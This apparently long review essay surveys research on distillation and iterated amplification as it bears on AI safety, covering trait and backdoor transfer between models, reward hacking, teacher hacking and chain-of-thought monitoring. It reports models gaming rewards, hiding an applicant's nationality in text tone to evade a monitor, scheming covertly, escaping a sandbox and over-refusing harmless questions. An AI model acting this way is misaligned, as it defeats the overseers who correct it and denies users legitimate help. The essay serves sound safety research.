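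|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on its answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, after training on its answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after on-policy distillation | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, after on-policy distillation | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The two disposition teachers differ by 31 points. The Qwen students trained on their answers differ by 28 points and the Granite students by 23, so training on correct answers about science transferred most of the difference. Granite comes from IBM and shares no base model with the teachers. A third student, Ministral, showed the same order.

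This seems to contradict the finding that subliminal learning needs a shared base model. A likely explanation is that a steering vector has some effects specific to one network and others that can transfer to any language model. Filtered number sequences contain only the first kind, while written reasoning can contain both. This fits a result by Draganov and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, that traits transferred between models when the teacher responded to a broad range of prompts. But Tang and Yen found much weaker transfer when the teacher was a Mistral model, and with that teacher the three Granite students hardly differed.

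The transfer was also narrow, as the students' willingness to carry out harmful requests did not consistently follow their teacher's attitude. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious in control scenarios where only property was at risk, so the change was a trade-off rather than a simple gain in safety.

Much of the signal was in a small number of words. Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same text and marked each position where the teachers would have continued differently, about 2% of the total. These were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the difference between the Granite students from 23 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not have this effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the difference.

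The last two rows of the table come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes every word and the teacher only scores them. The student still picked up the teacher's attitude. The students of the two fine-tuned teachers differed by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite, much less than in ordinary distillation, though the two experiments used different sets of questions. Most of the Qwen difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher produced almost the same student as the original teacher did.

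Later safety training narrowed the gap between the two teachers' students but did not close it. Tang and Yen used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. DPO reduced the gap between students of the original and harm-accepting teachers from about 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from 15 to 13 for Qwen. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm 65.5% of the time, more often than the original teacher's Granite student had before DPO. Further training could therefore outweigh the inherited attitude, at least on this test.

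### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

The teachers in the imprinting experiment had a tendency that could affect every answer they wrote. Theorists such as Hubinger worry more about a model that behaves badly only in rare situations. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation passes on these two kinds of trait differently.

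Some of their teachers had trained on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which gave them better scores on it. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a certain trigger, and they did so at least 99% of the time. Students then learned from these teachers in one of two ways. They could train on text the teacher had written, or they could match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Each method used either number sequences or answers to everyday instructions. These are the averages for four students:

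| | Before distillation | Teacher's numbers | Teacher's written answers | Probabilities on numbers | Probabilities on written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA (science questions) | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| Score on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusals on the trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

The backdoor hardly passed through text, but it did pass when students matched the teacher's probabilities on written answers, at rates of up to 85.5%. No student had seen an example of the backdoor. The teacher's full probabilities show that a refusal has become slightly more likely, even where the teacher does not refuse, whereas a sampled word shows only one of the teacher's options.

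The evidence for the benchmark result is weaker. Students can sometimes gain a little even from a teacher that has not trained on the benchmark, so Mansurov and colleagues also distilled one small student from such a teacher as a control. On GPQA, with number sequences, the benchmark-trained teacher's student beat the control by only 1.5 points, or three of 198 questions. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was almost 9 points, which is more convincing. The Gemma students barely improved on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher scored slightly lower there than the untrained model, so it had no gain to pass on.

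Mansurov and colleagues conclude that whether a property survives distillation depends on its structure, not on the data the student sees. But the data seem to matter too, since students trained to match the teacher's probabilities picked up far more of the backdoor from written answers than from numbers. The most successful trigger also consisted of words, including "name" and "many", that the researchers chose because they were common in the training text. A trigger that never resembles the training data, such as the factors of a huge number, might pass to the student less easily.

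In iterated amplification, training on written answers might filter out a hidden rule for misbehaving, but also a good rule that rarely applies. For example, if an overseer would always stop when told to, but nobody tells it to stop while it answers training questions, its answers may contain as little trace of that disposition as the backdoored teacher's answers contained of the backdoor.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

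In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately gave the teachers their traits. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models that companies had distilled from stronger reasoning models for ordinary purposes. It compared each one with an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions) of the same size.

The distilled models were better at mathematics than the ordinary models, but their language was slightly more toxic, with a score of 20.3% against 17.7%. They gave stereotyped answers to neutral prompts about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They also refused 32% of harmless questions about right and wrong, which the ordinary models almost never did. The safety score for resisting adversarial requests for harmful content fell from 80% to 20%.

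When a prompt contained people's personal details and examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models leaked the details 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models.

The comparison cannot show which traits the students inherited, because Kini and colleagues did not test the teachers. A stereotyped answer might come from the teacher, or the student might have lost some of its earlier training while it learned to reason at length. The study does show that a distilled model does not necessarily keep the good behaviour of an instruction-tuned one. A single safety score would not reveal this, since a model can become worse at resisting harmful requests and better at protecting private data.

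### Traits over many generations

Iterated amplification repeats distillation many times, so it matters whether a trait grows, fades or stays the same. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their predecessors' output for many generations. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

The first model in each series learned one of seven traits from a small set of examples. The traits included misanthropy, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), superstitious optimism and a gushing mystical style that the researchers call "bliss". In most of the experiments, each generation started again from the original model and trained only on the previous generation's writing. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if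 it scored at least 15 points higher in the fourth generation or later than in the first model.

Traits mostly faded or stayed level. When the models wrote documents instead of answering questions, only 12 of 270 series showed growth. The exceptions depended on small details. One series grew steadily more superstitious after starting from 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth generation. When the researchers repeated a run that had shown growth ten times, changing only the random choices, none of the repeats showed the same growth. For a sycophancy run, five of ten repeats showed growth.

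Growth also tended to ruin the model. The most superstitious one ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emoji, which any overseer would notice.

Traits grew much more reliably with a different method, in which each generation continued training from the previous one and learned by DPO to prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's. This pushed every generation further from the original model in the same direction, while most answers remained coherent. When each generation started again from the original model, the growth mostly stopped.

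Developers could run iterated amplification either way. Christiano and colleagues trained one student continuously in their puzzle experiments, but it learned to copy answers rather than to prefer one over another. Approval-based amplification with continuous training would be more like the case where traits grew, especially if the overseer slightly preferred whatever made the latest model distinctive. An overseer with other preferences could also weaken the trait.

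### If the trait is alignment

The results of Roe and colleagues suggest that a harmful trait that appears in one generation will probably not grow stronger in later ones, which people usually read as good news. But each student also has to get its alignment from its teacher. If every student starts from the same original model, students return to that model's habits as inherited traits fade, and good traits can fade as easily as bad ones.

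The imprinting results give a rough idea of the loss. The difference between the Qwen students was 88% of the difference between their teachers, and for the Granite students it was 75%. If every later round kept the same share and nothing restored the rest, the difference remaining after ten rounds would be:

0.88¹⁰ = 0.28

0.75¹⁰ = 0.06

This is probably too pessimistic. With 250 or more examples per generation, Roe and colleagues found that a trait could stay at about the same level, and in some series it lasted for at least 20 generations. Those teachers did nothing to correct their students, whereas in Christiano's scheme an overseer that cares about corrigibility would notice some of the loss and train against it. But that depends on the trait showing up in the student's ordinary work, which the backdoor experiments give reason to doubt.

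All of these traits were also easy to name. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues describe favourite animals and trees as simplistic, and say that more research is needed on how students acquire complex traits. A researcher who has told a teacher to love owls knows what to ask the student, but nobody knows what to ask when the teacher has learned an unintended aim. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% by penalising students for moving along the trait's direction, but they had to know the trait to find the direction. The prompt search by Hu and colleagues needs less prior knowledge, although it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

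The teachers in these experiments were also single models, whereas the teacher in iterated amplification is a person working with many copies of a model. Splitting the work among copies could dilute a trait, because each copy contributes only a part. It could also preserve the trait, because every copy has it and leaves the same slight patterns in its part.

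## Experiments on gaming the signal and on defences

Iterated amplification trains each student on a signal that only approximates what people want. A reward model predicts which answers the overseer would prefer, and a teacher model is an imperfect copy of whatever it learned from. Training favours anything that raises the student's score, including reward hacking, which is behaviour that exploits the signal's mistakes.

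### Over-optimising a reward model

To find out when higher scores stop meaning better answers, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. Asking people to judge enough of them is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher, then used the proxies either to select among a GPT-3 model's answers or to train the model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

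The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If the proxy were perfect, this would be the best possible way to choose, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure on an imperfect proxy by how far the chosen answers move from the model's ordinary ones. This distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is:

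KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward, starting from zero, then follows:

R = d(α − βd)

α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β determines how quickly the damage grows. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the improvement is gone, and beyond it the chosen answers are worse than ones picked at random.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values, the curve looks like this:

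| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still held for values up to 60,000.

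For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was R = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so the distance at which one method becomes harmful is a poor guide to the other. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the amount of data affects results. A developer therefore cannot use their results to calculate how many more comparisons a longer training run would need.

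Developers often penalise a student for moving too far from its starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for the length of the answers did not remove the decline.

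Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the true reward falls. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of true reward on average, so the average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises.

Optimising against a proxy lowers the actual quality of answers only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, longer answers may usually be better, so the proxy learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any the proxy trained on, and the proxy still scores them highly after the extra length has stopped helping.

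In this experiment, the gold model's judgments count as the truth even when they are mistaken, so the experiment does not capture the gap between what people say they prefer and what they actually want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable models might do so, in which case the paper's formulas may no longer hold.

### Replacing the overseer as the student changes

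Iterated amplification would replace the overseer in every round, which should help if the new overseer can judge the new student's answers. Gao and colleagues calculate how much it might help. Suppose a student travels a total distance d in k equal stages, and each stage has a fresh reward model. Each stage then contributes:

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Adding up the k stages gives:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

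The benefit of replacing the reward model is therefore βd log k, where k is the number of stages. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, two stages add 0.69 to the final reward, four add 1.39 and eight add 2.08. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same 0.69, so most of the benefit comes from the first few replacements.

This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that each new reward model judges its student as well as the first one did. An amplified overseer might do better because it has stronger helpers, or worse because the helpers have inherited the flaws it is supposed to catch. New reward models also don't reduce the loss from random noise, which is part of α.

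### Teacher hacking

A student that imitates a teacher can get closer to the teacher by copying its mistakes, even though the student has no reward to inflate. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student moves closer to the teacher and further from the truth.

The experiment used three models. An oracle with 3 billion parameters defined the ground truth. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first trained on a small set of the oracle's answers, and the student then trained only on the teacher's answers. In the main run, the models summarised news articles. The teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 prompts, and the student trained on the whole set 50 times.

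On prompts the student had not trained on, Tiapkin and colleagues found that its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The continued fall in distance from the teacher distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, where a student improves on its training examples but fails to match the teacher on new ones.

The problem disappeared when the student trained on fresh answers, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, and when the student went through the fixed set only one to three times. The cause was therefore reusing the same answers many times. When the set had half as many prompts with two answers each, or a fifth as many with five answers each, the student matched the teacher about as well but ended up further from the oracle.

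If the teacher generates new answers for every pass, 50 passes require 10 million summaries instead of 200,000. The extra work would be especially large in iterated amplification, where each answer may require a person and many copies of a model. Tiapkin and colleagues found that generating two or three answers per prompt in advance gave part of the benefit of new answers. They also describe a warning sign that developers can check without an oracle. In healthy training, the student's distance from the teacher follows a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and teacher hacking coincides with a departure from that line.

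### Students that learned the scores and collapsed

Fresh data does not help if the teacher gives bad scores to what the student writes, as can happen in on-policy distillation. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compare a run that worked with one in which the student collapsed into long, repetitive answers. These are the results on competition mathematics problems:

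| | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful run: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Successful run: teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed run: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

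Training showed no sign of failure. The loss fell smoothly in both runs, and even the collapsed student got more problems right than before. That student had learned its answers from what the teacher's scores favoured, not by copying the teacher, which almost never wrote such answers itself.

Repetition gets good scores because it is easy to predict. Suppose the student is writing a sensible but clumsy line of reasoning, and it gives the next word a probability of 0.9 while the teacher gives it 0.6. The signal for that word is ln(0.6/0.9), or about −0.41. If the student has instead just written the same sentence ten times, the student might give the next word of another repeat a probability of 0.99 and the teacher 0.98, so the signal is only about −0.01. When most signals are negative, training therefore discourages the reasoning much more strongly than the repetition.

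Reverse KL can be gamed in practice, although Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable". *Mismatch Matters* (2026) added repetitions to a student's text and found that sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between student and teacher by a factor of 63. In a case study from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student kept reasoning after it had reached a valid answer, then fell into loops of words such as "wait", and the teacher still gave many of those words high probability.

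Developers could have predicted the collapse before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the original student's answers into ten groups by the teacher's average signal. In the successful run, answers in the groups with the highest signals were shorter and more often correct. In the run that collapsed, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

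As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the successful run brought out abilities the student already had. The original student solved 73 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each, after a manual check. The trained student solved 65 with 256 attempts at each, all of which the original had also solved.

Using a stronger teacher made little difference. The collapsed student averaged 10.2% over four sets of problems with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 10.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one and 10.5% with a 30-billion-parameter one. This matters for amplification, which relies on making an overseer a better judge by making it better at producing answers.

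*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) found a similar gap in tasks with many steps. When the teacher took over from points the student had reached, it succeeded more often than the student in 11 of 12 combinations of models and tasks. A teacher may therefore be able to continue from a bad position even if its word-by-word scores don't convey to the student how to do so. The researchers also had the teacher rescore the student's words with a completed attempt in view, and measured how much the scores changed. An amplified overseer could similarly solve a task before judging the student's attempt, though this takes more computation than scoring alone.

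### Removing misleading examples

Developers can exclude bad answers from training if reinforcing them makes them more common. Cui and colleagues excluded every answer that reached the length limit. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student recovered from the early stages of collapse, and its average score rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of its answers were still used for training. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose by only half a percentage point, and scores fell on two of the four problem sets.

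A better defence was to train the student on worked examples first. This student never collapsed and reached 16.4%. It rarely wrote the kind of answer that the teacher wrongly favoured, so training had few such answers to reinforce. However, it was also more capable from the start, so preventing the collapse does not explain all of the difference.

Ignoring overlong answers helps only against a fault that developers have already identified. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, use a more general rule, which discards an attempt if the teacher's signal contradicts the known result. Let G be the average signal over an attempt, and let R be 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training keeps the attempt only if:

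(2R − 1)G ≥ 0

| | Positive average signal | Negative average signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Keep | Discard |
| Wrong answer | Discard | Keep |

For example, a wrong solution made of familiar steps might have an average signal of +0.1. Ordinary on-policy distillation would make it more likely, but the filter removes it. A correct solution in an unusual style might have a signal of −0.2, and the filter prevents training from making it less likely.

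Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, the filter raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter student. It beat the best competing method by about 3.5 and 2.5 points, respectively. It needs no extra attempts from the student or scoring by the teacher.

The rule may discard many good examples, because a student's total signal per attempt is usually negative on average. This average, taken over all the student's attempts, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. The rule may therefore discard a typical correct attempt and keep a typical wrong one. It also keeps or discards each attempt as a whole, so a wrong answer with one good step can still teach the student to avoid that step.

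The greater limitation for iterated amplification is that the filter requires someone to know which answers are correct, so it can't help with questions such as which of two transit systems to choose.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Some hacks take several steps, none of which looks bad alone. A student might first weaken a test and then pass it. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent such hacks without requiring the overseer to notice them.

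Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

The student can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. If the student weakens a test in step one, the high score in step two does not reinforce weakening the test.

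The simplest of their three experiments shows how this works. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. The agent can push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one takes 20. Their totals are:

Honest: 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

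Dishonest: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

Ordinary reinforcement learning learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the reward for the step that blocks the camera is only −0.01 plus the overseer's estimate, and the overseer does not rate blocking the camera as useful. The estimates in this experiment came from a policy that already behaved well, which is an optimistic assumption. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the estimates, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of look-ahead lengths at which it did the task well without blocking the camera.

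In another experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial, followed by code that passed them and did little else. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

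In the third experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped triggering the monitor but still used nationality, which it hid in the rewritten text by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

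The experiment shows that a model can learn a hidden code in ordinary training, but it does not show that monitoring causes this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used the tone of the summary. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on an action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the summary by the result. The student soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy. This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that an overseer might carry out an action and watch its early effects before judging it. Seeing the effects gives the overseer more information, but basing approval on them also rewards the student for effects that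 only look good.

The experiments are relevant to the choice between approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling because MONA keeps the overseer's approval of single actions and removes the reward over many steps. Removing that reward can leave good plans unrewarded, but an amplified overseer could reduce this problem because it has better foresight.

MONA would still have a drawback. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems available in early 2025.

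MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Training can also still reward a student for misleading the overseer about the action being judged. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps that the overseer can judge accurately. This is close to what informed oversight requires, though only for one step at a time. Finally, MONA stops rewarding long schemes but does not remove any tendency towards them that a model acquired elsewhere in its training.

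### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Another defence is to train the student to produce work that is easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. In an amplification loop, rewarding only correct answers could weaken the oversight that the next round depends on.

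Their alternative is a game between a small model that judges solutions, the verifier, and a larger one that writes them, the prover. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover gets a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.
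3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on how well it does this.
4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the examples for the next verifier.

The reward uses the verifier's score for a solution, V, minus the average score for that problem and role. Call the difference V′:

| | V′ above zero | V′ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness fits the role | +V′ | −1 |
| Correctness does not fit the role | −V′ | −1 |

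Suppose V′ is 0.8 for a wrong solution. A sneaky prover earns +0.8 for it and a helpful prover earns −0.8. A helpful prover can earn as little as −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, so it does slightly better with the wrong, convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because training became less stable when they put correctness first.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. New sneaky provers kept fooling a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation until the fifth round. A verifier ten times larger resisted them from the second round onwards, for as long as the researchers ran the attacks. The helpful prover also became more accurate, and by the end people could check its solutions as well as they could check the original model's. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to find, according to a pilot study that the researchers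 say may have been flawed.

This shows that making solutions clear to a small model can also make them clear to people, even though the training did not directly aim for that. However, the prover was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid it by first solving the problem in its own way and then writing a separate proof for the checker.

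A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If the second explanation is right, this is a problem for overseers built from copies of the student, whose mistakes would be the easiest for the student to predict.

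Training a judge against a sneaky prover is a kind of adversarial training, like Ziegler's work on the injury filter. It makes the judge more robust only against attacks that have already been found. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

Like Gan and colleagues' filter, the game needs known answers, because the program has to identify wrong solutions before it can reward a sneaky prover for them. A prover trained only to convince the verifier could fool the weaker verifiers with solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time. Debate might provide a signal without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which models trained only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models to judge correctly. The questions were about stories that the debaters could quote from,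 and a tool verified the quotations. The judges could have understood the text if they had been given it, but the overseer of a more capable student may not understand the argument even with all the text.

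## Evidence from the training of deployed models

AI companies already use other models to write training data, apply written rules and score answers when they train models for release. They have published little about the central step of iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard questions among copies of the current model. Deep Cogito uses the method's name for its products, but in its amplification step a single model reasons for longer.

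### The parts in use

Distillation is well established. The Qwen team's on-policy distillation, for example, cost far less than reinforcement learning, and no person judges the individual answers.

OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of previous ones, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The new model learns by imitation, but without an amplification step, the model it imitates is not necessarily stronger. Redwood is moderately concerned that if developers keep training models on the outputs of flawed predecessors, the flaws will be hard to remove from future models.

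Training with written principles has also moved from experiments into released models. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiment, a model used written principles to criticise and compare answers. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about how the company's written safety policies apply to a risky request before it responds.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written policy against scheming. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

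The training very probably caused the drop, since the researchers compared each model with a version of itself. However, a few serious failures remained, and the trained models may have become better at recognising when they are being tested, in which case some of the improvement would not carry over to ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning often relies on graders, which are language models that read a record of the student's attempt and give it a score that helps determine the reward. The evaluation signal comes from a model, and people mostly work on the system that produces it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers clean up their training data with both AI agents and manual review, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Graders stand in for people much as H′ stood in for H in the 2018 puzzle experiments.

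### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Before a reasoning model answers, it writes a chain of thought, a text in which it works through the problem. This text seems very useful for informed oversight, since if a student model plans to copy a picture, the plan may appear there.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read that reasoning.

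A small example shows the reason. Suppose a student can attempt a task honestly, which works half the time, or cheat in a way that nobody can detect from the answer. A correct-looking answer earns 1, but a grader that reads the reasoning gives 0 to any attempt that admits to cheating. The average rewards are:

| The student's behaviour | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
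| Tries honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and admits it in the reasoning | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

If the grader reads the student's reasoning, training removes mentions of cheating from that reasoning but does not stop the cheating. Training does not reward the student for hiding its plan if the grader sees only the answer, so a separate monitor can still find the plan in the reasoning.

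The drawback is in the second row, where the grader gives full reward for cheating that it could have caught. This drawback may be large, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A developer who follows this rule withholds information from the grader, and has to rely on better test environments and on signs of cheating in the student's actions.

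The rule therefore only partly conflicts with informed oversight. Christiano wanted one overseer to understand the student and set its reward. OpenAI divides the job between a grader that sets the reward without reading the reasoning and a monitor that reads the reasoning and alerts people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a whole transcript before deciding whether a person should intervene.

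OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The developers already knew about the incident when they ran this test, so it is weaker evidence than a live case. A live case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

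Keeping the monitor out of the reward does not remove all pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment through each reinforcement learning run and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify the run. If developers changed their methods until the alerts stopped, they might get a model that behaves well or one that no longer writes down what it is doing. Christiano gave a similar warning about training away every fault that inspection reveals. A few human decisions put much less pressure on a model than millions of automated scores do, but they also favor reasoning that does not trigger alerts.

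### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Developers have broken this rule by mistake several times. OpenAI found that graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, including in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists similar mistakes at Anthropic. One technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

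OpenAI investigated whether its mistake had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. This was mainly because graders given the reasoning produced much the same scores as graders without it, and because a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

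Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. A model might, for example, mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might lower its score only in those attempts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the wish but still have it, and the general measure of monitorability would not change. The reviewer put the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

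Even a weak influence on the grader could matter because these training runs are so large. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's verdicts. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the amount of training affected could be as high as:

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000 tokens

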